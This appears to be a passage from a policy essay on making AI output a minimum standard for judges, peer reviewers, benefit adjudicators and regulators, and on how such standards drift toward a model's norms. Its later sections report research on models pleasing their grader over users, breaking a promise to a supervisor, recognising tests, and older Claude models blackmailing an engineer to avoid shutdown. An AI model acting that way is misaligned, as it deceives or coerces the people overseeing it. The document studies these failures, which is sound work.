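The 2020 rules also give the results different weights. Judges should follow "guiding cases", a small set that the Supreme People's Court has selected and published, unless newer law conflicts with them. Other similar cases are only for reference. A judge who departs from an average of 200 ordinary theft sentences therefore doesn't break any national legal rule, even if the local software flags the draft as an anomaly.

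In December 2022, five months after the newspaper report, the court issued an opinion on AI in the judiciary. The opinion treated AI results as reference material only, a position Chen and Xu restated in 2026, and allowed judges to decline to use AI or stop using it at any time. The claim that judges must obey or answer to AI in every case therefore misdescribes the national rules.

It may still be close to the truth in some courts. The same December opinion supports using AI to warn of deviating judgments and lists this among tools for managing the courts. A judge may be free to ignore the software but still have to answer a division head who has received its warning. Luo's findings and the official documents can both be accurate, because the documents describe how judges relate to the software, while Luo mostly describes how they relate to their superiors.

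#### One alert, several possible rules

The software compares a draft judgment with other judgments and measures how much it differs from them. It does much the same thing however a court uses the result, but the court's leadership decides who sees it and what the judge must do next.

| Who sees the alert | What the judge must do | What the alert becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | Nothing | Advice |
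| The judge and the parties | Give a reason in the published judgment | A comply-or-explain rule |
| The judge and a superior | Win the superior's agreement before ruling | Something close to an outcome floor |

Even when an algorithm finds an unusual sentence, it takes a superior to make the judge reconsider it. One provincial high court left out this superior when it told Luo that it was moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Chinese courts had such supervision long before they had the software, but with it a division head who could once read only a few drafts a week can now learn about every unusual one.

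A court in another country that bought the same software wouldn't automatically get the same conformity, but judicial independence may not prevent it. Virginia's legislature already considers compliance with the guidelines when it reappoints judges, and it could easily add a report of each judge's deviations from an AI's recommendations.

The 2020 rules contain a better model for explanations. When a prosecutor or a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its reasons whether it followed that case and why. This sets a modest minimum standard for the court's reasons, and the judge owes the explanation to the people in the case. If the thief's lawyer cites a guiding case in which repayment led to a short sentence, the judge has to respond in writing, and the lawyer can challenge a weak response on appeal. The lawyer would have no explanation to challenge if the judge gave it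 only to a superior.

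## AI checks on peer reviewers, benefit adjudicators and regulators

A reasons floor suits institutions that examine documents, because the AI and the official can start from the same text and anyone can check afterwards whether the official addressed a point. Some conferences and one large benefits agency already use AI to find gaps in written work. American regulators have no such system, but the law requires them to answer significant written objections.

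### Paid reviewers against Claude

The best evidence that an AI can write better criticism than a qualified reader comes from peer review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 papers that academics had submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that reviews drafts before they go to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are well paid, don't learn the author's name, and must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Ten of the papers received two human reviews and the rest received one, for a total of 134. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review high or very high. These reviewers were therefore a much tougher comparison than the average unpaid referee.

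Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the guidelines that the human reviewers had received, and once with a prompt written for the AI and access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the reviews. It first identified, from the paper alone, which of seven areas were relevant, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables. It then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and in each relevant area, and scored each from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

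Claude's reviews with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing who wrote each review, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs across the overall and area-by-area rankings.

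The number of false claims matters more for a reasons floor, because an official who must answer every point wastes time on the false ones. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the counts for Claude's reviews without web search:

| | Claims checked | Wrong | Share wrong | Wrong claims per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% | 0.4 |
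| Human reviewers | 956 | 152 | 15.9% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the number of wrong claims divided by the 134 pairs. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the count might have left out mistaken remarks about other people's research. King and Worthington also found no invented sources in the AI reviews.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better, or what would happen to a field that relied on AI reviews. The experiment also did not cover the decision to publish, since rapidPeer tells reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The results therefore support an AI minimum standard for comments to authors much more strongly than one for accepting or rejecting papers. King and Worthington disclosed that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, though the finding that AI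 beats its reviewers is unfavorable to the service.

### Whether the grader simply liked AI writing

Language models can rate text higher when another language model wrote it. They can also give high marks to fluent comments that would fit almost any paper. If GPT-5.5 did either, some of Claude's 132 wins would reflect its style rather than the quality of its criticism.

King and Worthington chose a grader from a different company to reduce this risk. They also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude kept its advantage after this rewriting, and also when only reviews of similar length were compared. When GPT-5.5 was given the full manuscript along with the two reviews, it still preferred Claude's in at least 132 pairs.

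These tests make a preference for AI phrasing an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out a preference for the kind of content AI tends to produce. Suppose a human reviewer spends two pages on one fatal flaw in a paper's sampling, while Claude makes eight sound but smaller points and misses the flaw. A grader that values broad coverage would prefer Claude's review even after someone rewrote the human one. The former editors might have made the same mistake, because they had not read the manuscripts.

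*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other objections. Critics who went through the appendix found that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model had devised the grading dimensions, and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still thinks language models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts.

Planting known errors in papers tests more directly whether a reviewer catches important problems. Human reviewers may do badly on this test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The developers of the review system for the AI conference AAAI-26 tested it on 783 planted errors. It caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the same model worked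 from a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76 per cent) and worst on errors in a paper's claims to significance (45 per cent). One language model created the errors and another judged whether the review found them, so errors that people make may be easier or harder to catch.

### Journals and conferences that have tried it

Two comparisons at medical journals in 2026 gave conflicting results. King and Worthington report that human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. *AI as a peer reviewer* covers 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews came from an AI preferred the AI's. The AI reviews scored higher in all seven areas, and only the difference in politeness was small enough to be due to chance. The journals, models and instructions all differed, so the two results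 don't show which kind of paper an AI reviews well.

The cardiology study also shows a risk of using an outcome floor. The AI recommended major revision in 24 of its 41 reviews and rejection in the other 17, so it never recommended acceptance or minor revision. Human reviewers made one of those two recommendations in nine of their 77 reviews, and an outcome floor would have required them to justify it each time.

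AAAI-26 avoided this by asking the AI for criticism without a score or recommendation. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received at least two human reviews and one labelled AI review, which cost less than a dollar. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports a voluntary survey in which 47 per cent of the reviewers and committee members who rated the AI reviews agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, and the next most common was that it focused on minor issues.

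Only 14 per cent said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The rest may have read it and reasonably disagreed, or hardly read it. AAAI did not require an answer, so its records don't show which.

ICLR, another large AI conference, used AI in 2025 to criticise the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. The AI looked for three common kinds of problem, mainly to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. Reviewers received its comments about an hour after submitting a review, and could revise the review or ignore the comments. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see them. The paper reports that 27 per cent of those who received feedback revised their reviews, which made the reviews longer and, in blinded assessments, more informative.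 That is a substantial response to optional advice, though a more informative review doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision about the paper.

#### Turning advice into a minimum

Neither conference imposed a floor, because a reviewer could disregard the AI without a word. Fairly small changes to the rules would have created one:

| Practice | Change in the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI review beside the human ones (AAAI-26) | Reviewers must answer each serious weakness that the AI lists | Reasons floor |
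| AI feedback on draft reviews (ICLR 2025) | The conference accepts a review only after the reviewer has revised it or replied | Reasons floor |
| Tests with planted errors | The conference drops reviewers who catch fewer errors than the AI | Performance floor |
| AI recommendation (cardiology study) | Reviewers must justify a more favourable verdict | Outcome floor |

King and Worthington discuss putting the duty on authors. A journal could publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Authors know their own papers and have a strong incentive to expose false criticisms, but they have an equally strong incentive to explain away true ones, so an editor would still have to judge their answers. As Turner describes the scheme, the editor would also see a second AI review, produced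 with a private prompt, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt matters because an author could otherwise revise a paper until the public one stopped producing objections, without improving the research.

If reviewers had to answer the AI, many might hand that task to another AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an AI detector's finding that about 21 per cent of reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Rules against this are hard to enforce. At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. Of those under the looser policy, 36.5 per cent admitted at least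 one forbidden use, such as having a model identify a paper's weaknesses.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0 and 26.5 per cent. Neither policy allowed reviewers to ask for AI criticism, so the result doesn't show that such criticism is useless.

Conferences disagree about how much AI to allow. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) classifies 26 leading AI venues and finds that some forbid reviewers to use it, some allow it for tasks such as polishing text, and AAAI uses it actively. A conference can ban reviewers from using AI themselves and still have a reasons floor if it supplies the AI's points itself. ICLR now requires reviewers who use a language model to disclose it and attach the assessment they first wrote themselves. A conference with a reasons floor could collect that assessment before showing the reviewer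 any AI output, to record what the reviewer noticed unaided.

### Thirty checks on a disability decision

The US Social Security Administration built a tool for checking draft decisions before language models were capable of writing them. Its disability programme is the largest system of adjudication in the United States. Officials work through five questions: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe and lasting enough, whether it is as serious as one of about 200 listed conditions, whether the claimant can still do their old job, and whether they can do other work that exists in significant numbers. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges, then review by the agency's Appeals Council.

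*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how adjudicators can run a draft decision through the tool, Insight, which checks it for about 30 quality issues. The agency first had to define a good decision. Its manual required decisions to be accurate and "legally sufficient", which left much to the individual reviewer. The Appeals Council settled on a narrower standard, under which a decision must be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. Its members also mapped about 2,000 types of decision that the five questions could lead to, and its staff began recording their analysis on a structured form instead of in free text.

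These records let the appeals office count the errors that caused the Council and the courts to send cases back. Nearly all were inadvertent. Adjudicators with heavy caseloads had developed shortcuts that skipped a step, usually without affecting the result. An automatic check suits this kind of mistake because the adjudicator already accepts the rule and only needs to know that the draft doesn't follow it.

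#### Why a flag differs from a recommendation

Suppose a checker of this kind reported that the refusal letter in the back injury case doesn't discuss the doctor's opinion on sitting, even though the man was refused as fit for seated work. The referee could explain that the doctor's note predates a successful operation, or pay the benefit. The referee would need to look at only one document to check this report. Checking a recommendation to pay would require judging the whole case, and the recommendation could anchor the referee's judgment.

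A fixed list of defects also limits the referee's work. The agency decides in advance which omissions are serious enough to raise, so the referee doesn't have to deal with forty points from a language model. But the checker will miss any defect the agency didn't think to list, and a busy referee could treat a draft without flags as approved, like a green tick at Penda Health.

Flags can also influence results. The agency learned about common errors partly from cases that the courts sent back, and claimants rarely go to court over a decision to pay, so a list based on such cases may include more of the faults typical of refusals than of awards. If a referee can clear a flag either by writing another page of reasons for refusal or by paying, some doubtful claims will probably succeed because paying is quicker. The agency could check for this by comparing how often referees change the result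 after a flag with how often they change only the wording.

#### What the tool has achieved

The appeals office's productivity rose from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, while it was developing its data tools. But Glaze and colleagues attribute the rise to performance targets, a new workflow and faster training. The office used the time it saved to develop its AI projects, so the increase is not evidence that the checker works.

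A fall in the number of cases sent back would be better evidence, but still ambiguous, because appeal reviewers differ in what they send back and a letter can become harder to fault without the decision becoming more accurate. A stronger test would be to give the checker to a random half of adjudicators, then have other experts decide the same files independently, without knowing which adjudicators had it. Without such a comparison, the tool is a good example of how to design a minimum standard for reasons, but it is weak evidence that such a standard improves decisions.

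It also isn't a minimum standard as long as adjudicators can ignore a flag. It would become one if the agency required them to correct the draft or record an answer to each flag before issuing the decision.

### When a regulator misses a point

American agencies must give reasons for their regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case is *State Farm* (1983), in which the government had dropped a requirement for automatic restraints in cars without considering whether to require airbags. The Supreme Court held that a rule is normally arbitrary if, for example, the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

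This resembles a reasons floor, except that the court decides what the agency should have considered. Suppose an agency limits a solvent in workshops but never considers pregnant workers. After the rule is final, a union gives the draft to an AI, which lists sixty possible objections, including the failure to consider pregnant workers. If the court thinks the risk to these workers is an important aspect of the problem, it may set the rule aside whether or not an AI would have raised the objection. The list makes no difference if the court thinks the risk is unimportant. At most, it could help the union show that the agency might have found the point in a few minutes.

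The union would do better to run the AI earlier. American courts generally judge a rule on the record the agency had before it, and often refuse to hear objections that nobody raised in time. If the union had submitted the AI's point as a public comment, the agency would have had to respond to it if it was significant, whatever its source. So anyone can already impose a version of a reasons floor on a regulator by submitting good AI criticism before the comment deadline.

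#### Refusing to use a better tool

A court might also fault the agency for not using the AI at all. Coglianese's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that an agency may rely on an AI tool that it has shown to perform better than people, and that deliberately not relying on such a tool would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious. This is about as close as an American legal scholar has come to saying that existing law makes AI output a minimum standard for officials. Coglianese is predicting what courts would do, and he cites no case in which one has done it.

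The argument depends on validation, meaning proof that the tool does its job. An agency can validate a tool for a repeated task by comparing the tool's answers with outcomes or with human decisions. It can't do this for most regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, essentially sets one national standard per pollutant, so there is no series of past answers to check for errors.

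Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit for ozone. The answer, given with apparent certainty, was to lower it from 70 to 60 parts per billion. An administrator who based a new limit solely on that answer would lose in court, because the agency has to examine the health evidence, compare alternatives and predict their consequences. Coglianese's other examples show why confident wording is a poor guide. Google's Gemini listed the winners of two college football games before either had begun, and one was wrong. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used a language model to find veterans' health contracts to cancel, and the resulting list apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment.

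The objection is strong against an outcome floor for regulations, because such a floor would make an agency defend 70 parts per billion against a number with no analysis behind it. It is weaker against a reasons floor. If the AI's output includes the claim that the agency's analysis ignores outdoor workers, the agency can check whether that is true and whether those workers face a higher risk.

#### Drafting rules with AI

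Some officials have planned to use AI for more than criticism. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, discuss a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It allowed 12 minutes for human review of each AI-generated proposal. They also cite reports that senior officials at the Department of Transportation planned to draft proposed rules with Gemini "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". Ascher and Lewis accept that rubber-stamping on this scale may prove unrealistic, and use the scenario mainly to work out what the law requires.

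Under older cases about mathematical models, an agency that bases a rule on a model must explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the output reliable. People at the agency would also have to consider the public comments. One appeals court has warned that officials may breach that duty by depending on badly skewed staff summaries, and an AI summary could be skewed in the same way.

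Ascher and Lewis call substantive human involvement "a floor, not a ceiling", whereas an AI floor makes the AI's output the minimum. The two are compatible, since a rule could require officials both to do their own thinking and to answer an AI's objections. Ascher and Lewis's requirements would also apply when AI output is used as a benchmark, so an official who changed a rule only because of an AI objection would need a better explanation than "the AI objected".

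They also worry that an AI may be unable to question the premises of its instructions. If an agency drafts a rule with Gemini and then asks Gemini to find the gaps, the review may repeat the draft's oversights, especially if the prompt explains why the agency wants the rule. The agency could reduce this problem by using a different company's model, as King and Worthington did for grading, and telling it to argue against the rule. It should also keep the prompts so that a court can see whether the check was serious.

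#### Duties to test AI that already exist

The government already requires much of the work an agency would need to do to validate a tool in Coglianese's sense. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes White House budget office memos that apply to "high-impact" AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. An independent reviewer within the agency must look for gaps in that assessment. The agency must keep monitoring the system after launch, and it can't sign a contract that would prevent it from meeting these duties.

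Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI platform under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. They argue that existing laws on measuring government performance, evidence-based policy and procurement support continuing evaluation of AI tools. The main obstacles they see are a lack of money and a lack of independence, since an office that has championed a tool is badly placed to judge it.

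These duties cover only the AI, but setting a performance floor also requires the error rate of the agency's own staff, which the agency may prefer not to measure. If Coglianese is right, a study showing that the AI outperforms the staff would help anyone who wanted to sue the agency for not using it. To keep agencies from avoiding the comparison, the budget office could require them to include a sample of human decisions in every test of an AI that might do the same work.

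## How the standard can drift toward a model's own norms

A test that compares an AI with officials shows only how they compare at the time of the test. Suppose the benefits office tests its AI in January, finds it better than the referees and makes its output the minimum standard. A year later, the statute hasn't changed, but the AI recommends refusing claims like the one for the man's back injury, which it used to recommend paying. Referees who pay such claims now have to justify their decisions, though nobody in the legislature or the agency chose to require this.

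Benchmark drift occurs when the AI standard's requirements change over time without a decision by anyone with authority. If the legislature amends the definition of disability and the agency gives the AI the new text, the standard changes but doesn't drift. Improvements in the AI are harder to classify. An agency that ties its minimum standard to "the current version" of a model has presumably accepted that newer versions will find more of the relevant documents in a file, but probably not that a newer version may interpret "unable to work" more strictly.

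Outcome floors are the most prone to drift, because the official must justify every result that differs from the AI's. A reasons floor can drift when the model's output starts to include different points. A performance floor is safer as long as the auditors work out the right answers without the AI.

### Four causes

*The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) describes how courts and governments are coming to rely on commercial models. In March 2026, for example, the Los Angeles Superior Court partnered with an AI company for help with research, analysis and drafting. If a court used such drafts as its benchmark, the standard could change as soon as the vendor updated or replaced the model. The change could be large, because models differ in their norms as well as their skill. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave laypeople nearly opposite advice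 on whether to break a contract, so a court that switched from one to the other would reverse its benchmark on that question.

AI-influenced decisions can also become training data. Suppose an AI counts mixed-up dates slightly too heavily against asylum seekers. Tribunal members who see its drafts refuse a few more of these applicants and publish their rulings, and the next model, trained on those rulings, learns to treat refusal as normal. China's deviation alerts carry a similar risk, since they compare each draft ruling with past rulings that earlier alerts may have influenced. Confidential benefit files are less likely to reach a vendor, unless the agency's contract lets the vendor train on them.

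Training can also give a model aims and values that its developers did not intend. Developers reward a model for outputs that a grader, either a person or another model, scores highly. An environmental regulator's AI might have learned to raise objections with numbers in them because graders scored those highly. Under a reasons floor, the regulator's staff would then spend most of their time answering points about measurable costs and give less attention to harms that are hard to quantify.

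Finally, someone may shape the model on purpose. For example, an employee of the company that supplies a banking regulator's AI could secretly instruct it to give banks' own risk estimates the benefit of the doubt. Inspectors who wanted to be tougher than the AI would then have to explain why.

Deliberate shaping can also be open and lawful. Executive Order 14319 directs American federal agencies to apply principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when they select models. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" of more than 20,000 words that sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have. According to *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the document ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses above their users. A developer has every right to revise such a document for reasons unrelated to disability benefits, but the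 revision could still change which claims its model recommends paying, and the benefits office's standard would then have drifted.

### An illustration with two equations

A small invented model shows how these causes can combine. Place the referees and the AI on a scale of how strictly they read "unable to work", where 0 is what the statute means and higher numbers are stricter. Both start at 0. In each round, the referees move 0.3 of the way towards the AI, and retraining on their decisions moves the AI 0.2 of the way towards them. Training also gives the AI an unintended push of 1 towards strictness:

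referees' next position = referees + 0.3 × (AI − referees)

AI's next position = AI + 0.2 × (referees − AI) + 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the gap between them:

next gap = 0.5 × gap + 1

The gap settles at 2, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. At that distance the referees move 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per round, and the AI moves 1 − 0.2 × 2, which is also 0.6. Both keep getting stricter without limit while staying the same distance apart. An agency that monitored only how far its referees disagreed with the AI would see the gap widen for a few rounds and then stay constant, so it would miss the continuing drift.

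Now suppose something outside the loop, such as an appeal court that enforces the statute or a supply of decisions by people who haven't seen the AI's output, also pulls the referees 0.1 of the way back to 0 in each round. The AI stops moving when retraining cancels the push, which happens at a gap of 5 because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The referees stop when the two pulls on them are equal. At a gap of 5, the AI pulls them by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The outside pull is also 1.5 when the referees are at 15, because 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so they stop there and the AI stops at 20.

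| Round | Referees, no outside standard | AI | Gap | Referees, with outside standard | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | 2.0 | 15 | 20 | 5.0 |

The gap is wider in the arrangement that limits the drift, so an agency that took low disagreement as a good sign would prefer the worse arrangement. Even with the outside standard, the referees end up 15 points away from the statute, and more than 20 rounds pass before it is clear that they will stop drifting.

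The numbers are arbitrary, and a real push might change direction from one version of a model to the next, so the standard would wander instead of getting steadily stricter. Drift at an actual agency would depend on whether officials move towards an AI's views, whether their decisions and the AI's reinforce each other, and whether training gives models norms that nobody chose.

### Whether people adopt a model's views

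The evidence is strongest for the first of these. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early language model. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in another.

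People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, so they had not simply accepted its text to finish quickly. The effect was larger among people who hurried but still significant among those who took four to six minutes.

Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Even among participants who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

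The assistant's influence appeared in the first sentence and stayed about the same throughout the post, whereas good arguments would be expected to change people's views gradually as they read more of them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that the assistant partly changed how people formed an opinion in the first place. A later study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), supports this with interviews and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often turned to the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A referee who starts from an AI's draft might feel equally in control.

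Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, also found that people's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased writing assistant, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These topics are closer to what legislators and judges deal with.

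None of this shows how far a referee would move. Participants in the 2023 experiment spent about six minutes on the task and had no statute to apply, while a referee has training, precedents and the prospect of an appeal, all of which encourage decisions based on an outside standard. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided, yet opinions shifted by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The illustration assumes that people keep moving towards the AI round after round, which a single session can't test.

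### Feedback and lock-in

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to testing a loop. In one of its experiments, people judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in about 33 per cent of trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3 per cent of those in which it matched. Working with the biased AI also increased the participants' own bias. The 33 per cent is close to the 0.3 in the illustration, but it measures how often people changed their answers immediately, whereas drift depends on how much of the change lasts.

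A loop can also correct a bias, as the title of *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* implies. But the paper calls it naive to expect every AI system to include safeguards against stereotypes, even if engineers develop good ones.

In the illustration, feedback alone causes only limited drift. If the referees start at 0, the AI starts at 10 and training adds no push, the two meet at 6 and stay there. When there is a push, retraining on the referees' decisions slows the drift by holding the AI back. Without retraining, the AI would move by 1 per round instead of 0.6, and the referees would follow at the same speed.

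The greater danger of feedback is lock-in, where the standard stays where it drifted even after the cause is gone. Suppose the developer discovers the unintended push after 20 rounds and removes it. The referees are then at 10.8 and the AI at 12.8. They converge on 12 and stay there because each now confirms the other. With the outside standard, both would slowly return to 0.

A tribunal could get stuck in this way through its own case law. After ten years of stricter rulings, a lawyer who argued for the old reading of "unable to work" would have to cite old decisions against a long line of recent ones. The experiments above were far too short to show whether this happens. An office that had kept no decisions made without the AI would also find it hard to detect afterwards.

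### Norms that developers did not intend

Researchers have better evidence than they had a year ago on whether training produces unintended aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model learns to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. In one example, a user asked a model late in its training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

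One example could be a fluke, and ordinary tests can't show whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the intended goal. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that both kinds of model behave exactly alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which said that graders preferred one way of writing a piece of code and the developer preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If the first copy used the first style 70 per cent of the time and the second copy used it 40 per cent of the time, the model would have a "grader gap" of 30 points.

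They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, and their honesty depended more on what they thought was being rewarded. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Whether a late version broke the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders rewarded finishing the task or admitting failure.

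To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its grader. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, which suggests the method measures what it is supposed to. But o3 is an old model, and the versions people use have had safety training. The study shows that training can make a model more inclined to please its grader, but not how much of that inclination remains in a finished product.

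In a benefits office, such a model might base its recommendations more on what it predicts a reviewer will approve of, such as a long letter with many citations, than on what the file supports. It might also do well on the office's own tests because it treats the office as the grader.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove unintended tendencies. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a statement of his team's plans at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from a model's stated reasons why it reached a result.

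Outside reviewers have had trouble ruling out hidden aims. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which Anthropic had the right to redact but did not. In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

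That review concerned catastrophes, and a model that is safe in that sense could still read a benefits statute too strictly. None of these studies, including those on writing assistants and feedback, tested an AI that an institution used as a benchmark for its officials. They make each step of the illustration plausible on its own, but nobody has shown all the steps occurring together in a court or agency.

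### Reasons to expect less drift

Human standards drift too. Virginia's judges gradually followed fewer of the recommendations for diversion, apparently without anyone deciding that they should. New officials arrive, caseloads grow, and an office's idea of a convincing doctor's note changes. Nobody can test how last decade's referees would have judged this year's files, but an agency that keeps an exact copy of its AI can run new files through that copy to see what has changed.

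Drift towards a model's norms could also be an improvement, for instance if officials used to treat one ethnic group more harshly than another. But in that case the agency could adopt the model's approach openly and give its reasons, rather than let the standard change unnoticed.

There is also some evidence that developers can give a model values that carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training these models on thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

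Training Claude to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better still. It brought misbehaviour close to zero and improved results on a broader assessment. Training on examples that resembled the test took 28 times as much text to reduce misbehaviour to that level. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, and the benefit lasted through later training.

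These results are compatible with Lindsey's more pessimistic statement, because Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between methods. They also warn that training a model directly on a test can raise its score without improving its behavior elsewhere. An agency should therefore keep its test files away from the vendor.

AI can now do some of this corrective work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test that the agents had not trained against. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers had already described all ten faults and could measure them. A gradual change in how a model interprets "unable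 to work" isn't on any public list of faults, so the agency would have to notice it first.

### Freezing the benchmark

An agency could adopt one version of a model and refuse updates. This addresses replacement by the vendor and stops later training from changing the benchmark. The agency would need either a contract that keeps the old version available or a model it can download and run on its own computers. The agency would also have to freeze the model's instructions, because a short hidden prompt was enough to make GPT-3 argue for one side in the 2023 experiment.

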